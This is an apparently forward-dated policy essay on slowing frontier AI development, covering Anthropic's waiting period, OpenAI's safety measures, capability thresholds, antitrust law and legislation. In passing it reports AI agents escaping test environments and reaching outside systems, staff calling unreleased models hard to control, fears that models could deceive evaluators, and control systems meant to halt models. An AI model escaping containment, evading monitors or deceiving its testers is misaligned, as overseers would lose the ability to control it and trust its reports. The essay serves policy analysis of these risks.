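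The waiting period has more effect because it interrupts the loop in which each model speeds up work on the next. The table shows how long it would postpone three milestones if labs used it throughout the period of rapid progress. The last column comes from *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026), and the others come from Lifland.

| Waiting period | AI fully automates AI research | AI can do nearly all white-collar work | Superintelligence |
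|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks later | About 4 weeks later | 37 days later |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months later | 3.5 to 5 months later | 126 days later (for a 60-day wait) |

The delays are modest because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. A simple calculation shows why. Suppose that better models double the speed of research every year, and that researchers always have to use models that are w days older than the best available. Research then runs at

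2^(−w/365)

of the speed it would otherwise have. That is 97% for a 14-day wait and 89% for a 60-day wait. But if research speed doubles every three months, the figures fall to 90% and 63%. This leaves out the further delay that builds up because later models also arrive later.

The same rule therefore slows ordinary progress only a little but slows a runaway loop much more. This is why Amodei compared the wait to "a control rod", the part of a nuclear reactor that keeps the reaction from accelerating out of control.

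Both sets of estimates use the AI Futures Project's model, so they don't independently confirm each other, and Lifland's figures are the middle of very wide ranges. Still, a 60-day wait would have to be about three times as effective as Gould and Bostock estimate to gain even one year. Lifland also generously assumed that the wait would apply to every small improvement, but a lab could weaken the wait by deciding that an upgraded model did not advance the frontier, or by classifying research that improves both safety and capability as safety research.

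Amodei and Lifland also disagree about how much time would be enough. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than America's lead over China, so he would stop AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international slowdown. Amodei considers a pause "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first.

Another commenter on StanislavKrym's post, RogerDearnaley, used rough numbers to explain why a lab that fears disaster might keep going. A lab might put the chance of a good outcome at about 80% if it builds advanced AI quickly, and only about 60% if somebody else does. By those estimates, stopping alone would make a good outcome less likely. The reasoning is valid, but every lab that considers itself the most responsible can use it, and they can't all be right about being the most responsible.

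Another objection is that Anthropic is giving away its lead, which is hard to reconcile with the complaint that the steps are too small. If the six-week delay postpones new capabilities by only a few days, it can't give competitors much of a technical lead. Anthropic could still lose customers, because its next product may arrive six weeks later even if its research has barely slowed.

### OpenAI's reply

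OpenAI answered the same day with *People must remain in control of the future*, signed by Sam Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, summarises the two principles it proposed for the whole industry:

- There should be limits on how capable superintelligence can become relative to people. The limits can loosen as safety methods improve and people's own abilities grow.
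- Before a lab passes each capability threshold, it should have to show that it has adequate safeguards.

Altman and Brockman argued that shared rules would keep careful labs from falling behind. They said OpenAI had paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, after an agent escaped from its test environment, "at a real competitive cost". But they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a lab that broke the rules. Without these details, a competitor could endorse both principles without changing what it does.

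The reply was less of a reaction than its speed suggests. In October, OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* had already supported pacing through collective action and government intervention, and promised concrete proposals soon.

It had also begun to change its rules for models that the public never sees. Its paper *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, argued that labs should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning. In this later stage of training, a model practises tasks such as writing code and receives rewards for doing well.

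On 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out protections for research, internal use and public release. During research, OpenAI keeps models in isolated environments without direct internet access. According to 凤凰网, a central system called Control Room can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order, and the models also stop if Control Room fails. Once staff start using a model, it may be able to reach the internet and the company's code and internal messages, so OpenAI also monitors what it does. These protections make an accident less likely, but they don't limit how fast OpenAI can use AI to improve AI.

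### A common measure of progress

Any agreement to slow down needs a way to tell how far each lab has got. On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed one. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argued for perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text after pretraining. If a model gives probability p to each piece of text that actually comes next, then over N pieces its loss, or log-perplexity, is

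loss = −(1/N) × (sum of log p).

A small drop in a model's loss, which means its predictions have improved, can accompany a large change in what the model can do. 凤凰网 reports that OpenAI put the loss at about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.91 for GPT-4, and that a model at about 0.76 began solving open mathematical problems. If these figures use natural logarithms, the typical probability the models gave to the right continuation rose from 37% to 40% and then to 47%.

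Pachocki wanted labs to adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements. No lab would cross a limit until its methods for understanding and monitoring AI had reached an agreed milestone. He worried about the period before AI can improve itself without people. In that period, AI might help researchers discover much better ways of pretraining, perhaps as early as 2027, and capabilities could then jump.

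Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He welcomed the proposal and published Anthropic's loss figures, but thought loss alone would make a poor limit. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) reports three objections.

Loss doesn't measure anything a model gains from reinforcement learning. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's index of general capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped the less capable model first. Labs could also cheat by altering their training to make the loss look worse without weakening the model. A limit on pretraining alone would also encourage them to do more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely than pretraining to produce misaligned models.

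The first objection is strong because it rests on actual models that a limit would have ranked in the wrong order. To address it, Kaplan proposes tracking not only loss but also a finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. These reflect the real danger more closely but are harder to measure. METR spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic estimating that speedup and still ended up with a very wide range.

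### Did the "race to the top" work?

Amodei's "Race to the Top" strategy depends on rivals copying a lab's good practices. In the second essay, he admits that the strategy creates "a real tension", because being ahead gives a lab more influence over others but also accelerates the whole field.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic is drawing its rivals into two races, one towards superintelligence and one towards a safety standard he considers woefully inadequate. He also points out that, by Amodei's own account, a lab can set a good example without being in the lead.

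Rivals can easily copy a statement, so the test for autumn 2026 is whether they also copied steps that required them to give something up.

| Step | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Give outside evaluators access like an employee's | Committed in September; announced METR's team in October | Started a first phase of embedded assessments on 16 November |
| Assess the risks of internal training and use | Now wants the law to require it | Began in summer 2026, according to Amodei's essay |
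| Publish figures for pretraining loss | 4 December | 22 November |
| Delay or pause training | At least six weeks from November, as a precaution | September, after an agent escaped |
| Wait before a new model helps to improve later ones | 14 days, as an experiment | No equivalent reported |

The first row is the best evidence for Amodei. About two months after his essay, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that four outside organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, would examine its models and safeguards from inside the company. This is a real concession because the evaluators may find and publish something embarrassing. But OpenAI had its own reasons to accept more scrutiny after the Hugging Face incident, and Amodei notes that a White House accord had recommended similar steps, so Anthropic's example may not have been decisive.

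OpenAI published its loss figures first. Pachocki acknowledged that publishing them "gives competitors a clearer picture of where we stand". *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo thanking OpenAI for sharing more than Anthropic had. Twelve days after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic's Kaplan said he was "responding in kind". A disclosure by either lab can therefore quickly lead the other to follow, even when the information could help competitors.

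There is no comparable evidence that labs copy each other in taking steps that directly slow them down. OpenAI's September pause came before Anthropic's 14-day delay and followed a failure at OpenAI, so neither lab was clearly copying the other. By 5 December, OpenAI had had less than a week to respond to Anthropic's delay. So far, the labs have matched each other in allowing outside scrutiny, but the harder test of the theory is whether one will slow its research because the other has.

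### Everyone else

The November exchange was mainly between Anthropic and OpenAI, but a slowdown by those two could let others catch up. Google DeepMind's safety framework already covered large-scale internal use of models that could advance AI research, and both Google and Meta had taken part in METR's earlier pilot assessment of AI agents inside companies. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* noted in August that Meta had also disclosed incidents in which its models reached real organisations during tests. These steps all predate Amodei's second essay, and none of them limits how fast Google or Meta develops AI.

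It is unclear whether Google, Meta, xAI or the Chinese labs have since delayed any training to slow self-improvement. Chinese developers had responded to news of Mythos by trying to close the gap, and Amodei says they are rarely more than 6 to 12 months behind. If that is right, a six-week delay would use up about an eighth to a quarter of the American lead, assuming it delays Anthropic's progress by the full six weeks.

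### Who would benefit from a slowdown?

Critics of both companies suspected that the leaders wanted to stop others from catching up. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, called Amodei's legislative plans obvious regulatory capture, meaning that a company shapes regulation to suit itself. 凤凰网 reports that Sacks objected to a sample bill from Anthropic that counted any model trained with at least 10^25 calculations as a frontier model. He put the real frontier at about 10^27, a hundred times higher, and warned that a small company adapting an open-weight model could face the same audits and embedded evaluators as a large one.

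Sacks has a good point about fixed costs, because a team of evaluators is a much heavier burden for a start-up than for Anthropic. His figure for the frontier is less certain. 凤凰网's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) quotes Anthropic's Sam McCandlish as saying that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, each took less than 10^26 calculations to train, and often far less. If so, a threshold at Sacks's level would miss some of the most important models.

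The charge also fits the proposed law better than the voluntary steps, which so far restrict only Anthropic. But investors don't seem to have expected those steps to be very expensive. Parekh, citing Reuters, notes that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day of the announcement, though one morning's rise is weak evidence of what a delay will cost.

### The staff who doubt it can be done safely

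Some of the strongest criticism came from inside the two companies. On 24 November, Axios reported that employees of Anthropic and OpenAI had clashed with executives over unreleased models far more powerful than any available to the public. The report, which Farrell (2026) summarises in *Staff at Anthropic and Open AI sound alarm on advanced models*, drew on more than two dozen sources. The models had become much better at reasoning and had been difficult, "if not impossible", to control during tests. Some staff wanted to stop training completely, while others believed they could bring the models under control. Several described executives as out of touch with the safety problems.

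Two dozen people, most of them anonymous, can't show how common these fears are among thousands of employees, but they may have seen models that outside critics have not. Kaplan's data, published ten days later, confirm part of the account. The data include three unreleased Anthropic models, from August, September and November. The November model scored well above Fable 5.2, the company's strongest public model. Tests of public models therefore reveal little about the most capable models in use.

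One researcher told Axios that models smarter than people "will in fact be able to trick us successfully". If that is right, it weakens the case for both release and a short waiting period. A fourteen-day wait gives researchers more time to examine a new model, but if the model can deceive them, more testing may only make them more confident in a wrong answer.

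## What could let competing labs slow down together?

A lab that slows down alone may lose customers and influence, and the world may be little safer if its rivals carry on. Several labs might prefer to slow down together, but each would hesitate to go first. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two labs each value a shared slowdown at 10 and a race at 6. A lab that slows alone gets 2, and one that races while its rival slows gets 8. If a lab thinks its rival will slow with probability p, slowing has an expected value of 2 + 8p and racing has an expected value of 6 + 2p, so slowing is the better choice only if p is above two-thirds.

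A mechanism for slowing down together has to make a lab more confident that its rival will slow down too, or reduce what the lab loses if the rival doesn't. It must also be legal, because competition law forbids some agreements between rivals. If the risk of a lawsuit cut the value of a shared slowdown from 10 to 9, a lab would need to be 80% sure that its rival would slow down too.

### Private reports to the government

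In *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities*, O'Brien and colleagues (2024) proposed that labs report dangerous capabilities to a coordinator in the US government. The coordinator would pass the important reports to agencies and companies that could study the danger and prepare defences. Rivals would hear nothing at first, so they would have less reason to hurry. In Ding's example, the chance that a rival accelerates was 61% without a private channel and 8% with one.

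A lab that reports a dangerous capability doesn't learn whether its rivals have found the same thing or intend to hold back. Only the coordinator could know that, and only if most labs reported. It could then ask all of them to wait. But labs may not trust the government with this information. Anthropic warned officials about Mythos in the same month that the Defense Department designated the company a supply-chain risk.

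Officials may also put speed first. By 2 June 2026, President Trump had signed an order on voluntary collaboration with labs including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Fortune (2026) reported that he had cancelled an earlier signing because he disliked the text and didn't want to "get in the way of that lead" over China.

### The Frontier Model Forum

Labs can also share safety information. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set up an industry non-profit, the Frontier Model Forum, in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta later joined. In March 2025 the forum announced an agreement for members to share information, but Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, found very few public details of how it works. The forum also runs a fund for independent safety research.

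If labs shared their accidents and near misses, they could avoid repeating each other's mistakes. In 2026, models at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all reached outside systems during tests. A lab that heard early about a rival's leaky test environment could have checked its own.

This kind of cooperation needs little trust, since even a selfish lab gains from learning how to avoid an accident. For the same reason, it does little to slow a race. A lab that knows how a rival's test went wrong still doesn't know whether the rival will delay its next training run. The members Felstead lists also don't include xAI or any Chinese developer.

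### Evaluators inside the labs

Embedded evaluators, who work inside a lab with access similar to an employee's, address trust more directly. In Amodei's plan, they would check that the lab keeps its promises, report incidents, and help assess how it trains its models. He compares them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks.

An organisation that worked inside several labs could tell each one whether the others were keeping to an agreed delay, without revealing how the others' models work. METR is well placed to do this because Anthropic and OpenAI have both given it inside access.

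But a lab that invited its evaluators can stop inviting them, which a bank can't do with its supervisor. Evaluators may soften their criticism to keep their access, and even blunt ones may be unable to publish their evidence, as METR found when Anthropic redacted most of its strongest material. An evaluator who finds a lab breaking a promised delay also can't stop it and can only tell others, so rivals may not learn of it until they have lost ground.

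### A common threshold

Before labs can agree to slow down at a dangerous level of capability, they must agree on what that level is. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 20 July 2026) argues that the labs' existing thresholds are too different to compare. Anthropic has no threshold for hacking. Google DeepMind's depends on how much harm a model would add, while OpenAI's depends on what the model can do, so the same model could reach OpenAI's "High" level without reaching Google DeepMind's threshold.

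One proposal is for labs to adopt a common minimum threshold and a shared way of measuring it. Any lab could set a stricter threshold, but none could claim to meet the minimum by using an easier test.

For hacking, they convert each threshold into expected harm. The yearly harm from one kind of attack is

N × P × h,

where N is the number of attempts, P is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and h is the average harm from a success. The harm a model adds is this total with AI minus the total without it. Suppose, with invented figures, that criminals make 10,000 attempts a year, 2% succeed, and each success costs $1 million. The yearly harm is $200 million. If AI raises the number of attempts to 15,000 and the success rate to 3%, harm rises to $450 million, so AI has added $250 million.

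The success rate can jump because an attack has several stages and all of them must work. Raising an attacker's chance at each of four stages from 50% to 70% raises the chance that the whole attack succeeds from about 6% to 24%.

Anterola and colleagues then adjust AI-enabled harm for how a lab releases the model. They multiply it by 1 if the lab offers the model to the public through its own servers, by less if it restricts access, and possibly by more if it publishes the weights. The $250 million in the example would become $50 million if restricted access had a multiplier of 0.2, or $375 million if open weights had one of 1.5. A lab could therefore stay below the common limit by holding back capability or by choosing its users more carefully.

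The paper's inputs are weak. It puts worldwide harm from cybercrime at about $500 billion a year, but with a 90% confidence interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion. It uses its own illustrative values for the release multipliers and success rates, and it proposes no numbers for biological weapons, citing too little evidence.

They treat automated AI research differently, because faster research isn't tied to one kind of harm. They measure AI progress, establish a baseline trend, and check whether a new model breaks it. They calculate that Mythos represented progress at about 2.7 to 3.3 times the baseline rate, below their proposed trigger of five times.

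Outsiders could apply the same test to every lab, but the trigger may be set too high. At five times the baseline, a lab makes five months of ordinary progress in one month, which leaves little time to negotiate a response. METR used a different method, but its main estimate of Anthropic's speed-up was only 1.9 times when Anthropic declared in November that it had met its own threshold. A trigger of two times might come early enough to be useful, but it would be easier to set off by mistake because such estimates are so uncertain.

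A common threshold also doesn't settle what a lab must do after crossing it. Anterola and colleagues want independent audits now and enforcement once an oversight body exists.

### What antitrust law allows

American antitrust law lets competitors cooperate in many ways but is hostile to agreements that limit what they offer customers. Felstead identifies four concerns about cooperation between AI labs: limits on output, price-fixing, dividing up markets, and sharing commercially sensitive information. The table applies these concerns to some likely forms of cooperation. Its ranking is rough because no court has ruled on these cases.

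| What the labs share or agree | Legal risk | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Accidents and near misses | Low | Labs can describe a failure without revealing business plans |
| Safety tests and techniques | Low | Each lab still decides what to build and when to sell it |
| A common safety standard | Moderate | It could raise quality, or shut out smaller competitors |
| Training schedules and launch dates | High | Each lab could adjust its plans to its rivals' |
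| An agreement to delay training or release | Highest | Customers get better products later than they otherwise would |

A lab that wants assurance needs to know how far its rivals have got and when they will train their next models. Unfortunately, this information is near the bottom of the table. An independent evaluator could hold it without passing it on, though using a go-between would not make an illegal agreement legal.

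A safety motive may not be a defence either. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against the National Society of Professional Engineers, which had forbidden its members to compete on price. The society argued that cheap engineering would endanger the public, but the court would not accept the defence that competition itself was dangerous. An agreement between labs to delay dangerous models could face the same objection, even if the danger is much greater.

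On 18 September, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, alleging that the companies had illegally agreed to slow down and that this would make their subscriptions less valuable. According to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026), the complaint relies mainly on the events of 12 September, when Amodei published his first essay on pacing and Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed with him. It also cites a July statement in which senior staff at several labs described "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" their work.

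The plaintiffs may struggle to prove there was an agreement. Praising a rival's essay is different from promising to do what it recommends, and Amodei had written that some forms of coordination would need government support. But the case could discourage cooperation even if it fails, because a lab's lawyers may now advise executives not to discuss a slowdown.

The plaintiffs don't object to a lab slowing down on its own. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that they also don't object to the companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation. So a fairly safe route is for each lab to announce its own delay and hope that others follow, while all of them ask for a law making the delay compulsory.

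### Exemption or guidance?

Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption from antitrust liability so that they could coordinate a slowdown. As the headline indicates, the administration suspected them of trying to protect their position from competitors. Federal Trade Commission Chair Andrew Ferguson doubted the sincerity of companies that sought both regulation and an exemption, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. Hanley and Rao (2026) called the request "a ruse" in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

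In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed with Amodei that commercial incentives can make the dangers worse, but objected to letting the industry police itself. He pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei, its chief executive, proposed slowing it.

Whether a slowdown favours the leader depends on its design. If every lab had to halve its rate of progress, the leader would keep its advantage for longer. If labs had to stop at a fixed level of capability until their safeguards improved, the leader would have to stop first and the others could catch up. An exemption for the second kind of agreement would be easier to defend against the charge that it shields leading labs from competition, though it could still protect them from newcomers if the safety rules were expensive to follow.

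Most of the experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal antitrust exemption but thought guidance from the authorities would help. The chamber is a business lobby, but it chose experts from across the political spectrum. One noted that industries have often used safety as an excuse for standards that restrict competition. Another feared that rules written by Congress would soon become obsolete as technology advanced, whereas agencies can easily change or withdraw guidance.

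Some experts suggested business review letters, in which the Justice Department tells companies whether it intends to challenge a plan. Such a letter could reassure labs that want to share test results or set a standard. It wouldn't stop customers from suing, so it offers less protection to labs that agree to a delay. Evan Miller, an antitrust lawyer, argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing routes leave labs more room for joint safety work than the dispute over an exemption suggests.

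Felstead would also consider legislation modelled on existing laws for joint research. Under one such law, the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, companies that notify the government of a joint project pay only actual damages, instead of triple damages, if they lose an antitrust lawsuit over it. A similar law would suit labs that want to build safety tests together, but it would be a poor fit for a promise to do less research.

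### The White House Accord

On 29 September, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, using the president's preferred term for AI. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker NVIDIA. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of protection that companies with frontier models should have:

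1. Internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and behaviour during training and use, and keep it from hacking other systems.
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether the company fixes the problems they reveal.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them.

The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards. They left open whether the measures should eventually become law.

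The accord creates no new legal duties. Trump called it "morally binding" and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Amodei called it only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

The agreement's main value for a slowdown is indirect. It includes xAI, which was missing from the Frontier Model Forum, and its third layer gives every signatory a reason to admit outside evaluators. But none of its four layers requires a company to delay anything, so a lab could have excellent controls, pass every audit and still train its next model as fast as possible. The president's approval of regular meetings may make it easier for labs to discuss standards, but it doesn't protect them from a lawsuit if they discuss launch dates.

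### Competing bills in Congress

A law could give labs stronger assurance than any promise that their competitors will slow down too. If every lab is legally required to wait, none has to trust the others to do so voluntarily, and complying with the law is not collusion. The difficulty is getting a law that is strong enough.

On 16 October, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and examine labs and their models periodically. They would have 72 hours after finishing an assessment to report any imminent danger the bill covers. The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or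 seriously injuring more than 50 people, through a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a loss of control.

The main bill competing with Anthropic's draft is the FRONTIER Act, from Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argued that Anthropic's draft was much weaker and might even make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model. Hashim also feared that passing a weak law would use up the chance to pass a stronger one.

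The word "imminent" is the biggest problem. The government forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 in June, but it would have struggled to prove that the model was about to cause a billion dollars of damage. The requirement fits recursive self-improvement even less well, because the danger may come from a model that nobody has built yet. Still, a demanding test has some justification. Anthropic believed the June order was based on a weakness that other companies' models shared, and a government with very broad powers could use them against a company it disliked.

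Critics could also object to letting labs pay their own evaluators. The payment couldn't depend on the findings, but an evaluator who hopes to be hired again would still have a reason to avoid harsh ones.

Anthropic said the draft reflected policies it had advocated publicly since June. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company also promised to revise the draft after the criticism. The principles Amodei published on 30 November went considerably further.

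| | Anthropic's draft, October | Amodei's principles, November |
|---|---|---|
| Who tests models | Registered evaluators, whom labs may pay | The government or licensed third parties, as well as evaluators inside the labs |
| What the authorities could block | A model's release or use, if the danger is imminent | Releases and internal training |
| Wait before a new model helps build the next | None reported | Perhaps 60 to 90 days at first |
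| State laws | Overrides some of them | States could go further in most areas |

Parekh adds that Amodei wants to block training or deployment when a lab's safety work has not kept up with its models' capabilities. Mowshowitz, who often criticizes Anthropic, strongly agreed with Amodei that states should stay free to set stricter rules and that obeying a federal law should not protect a company from lawsuits over harm it causes.

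It isn't clear why Anthropic changed its position. It had faced six weeks of criticism, but its own concern about self-improving AI had also grown. In early November the Democrats had won both houses of Congress, which made a strong law more likely. They take control in January 2027, but a bill would normally still need the signature of a president who has said that AI companies should police themselves.

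### If some labs stay out

An American law could cover every large American lab, but a voluntary agreement might not. NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, opposed Amodei's first plan, according to Parekh, while the leaders of OpenAI, xAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft supported it within hours. NVIDIA profits from every lab's demand for chips, so Huang's opposition is unsurprising.

A slowdown can help even if only some labs take part. In Gan's model, one lab slowing alone achieved about a quarter of the risk reduction that all three achieved together. A partial slowdown helps more against accidents than against misuse, because criminals can turn to any capable lab that stayed out.

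The strongest argument against an American slowdown is that Chinese developers may overtake American labs. They already publish the weights of models that come close to the leading American models at hacking. Amodei estimates that American labs are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead. If American labs waited longer than that, the most capable models might come from companies that had made no commitments, and American labs would have less influence over how others handled those models.

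The best reply to concerns about China is that a lead is useful only if a lab uses it. A lab that is nine months ahead can take three extra months to improve its safeguards and still be ahead, and a catastrophic accident in California would do just as much harm even if China were behind. Amodei also favors tighter restrictions on selling advanced chips to China, which could lengthen the lead while American labs slow down. Chinese developers have shown some restraint too. Z.ai, for example, briefly held back the weights of GLM-5.3.

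That reply justifies a short delay better than a long one. Amodei thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger, but he estimates that the American lead would cover at most one year. A longer delay would need much more effective chip controls or an agreement with China.

Chip controls and an agreement to slow down may be hard to combine, since a country that is losing access to chips has reason to suspect that a proposed slowdown is another way to hold it back. But the United States could also offer to relax the controls in exchange for an agreement. So far the two governments have taken a smaller step. During a state visit in September, the White House set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. A hotline could keep an accident from turning into an international crisis, but it gives neither country a way to check whether the other has slowed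 down.
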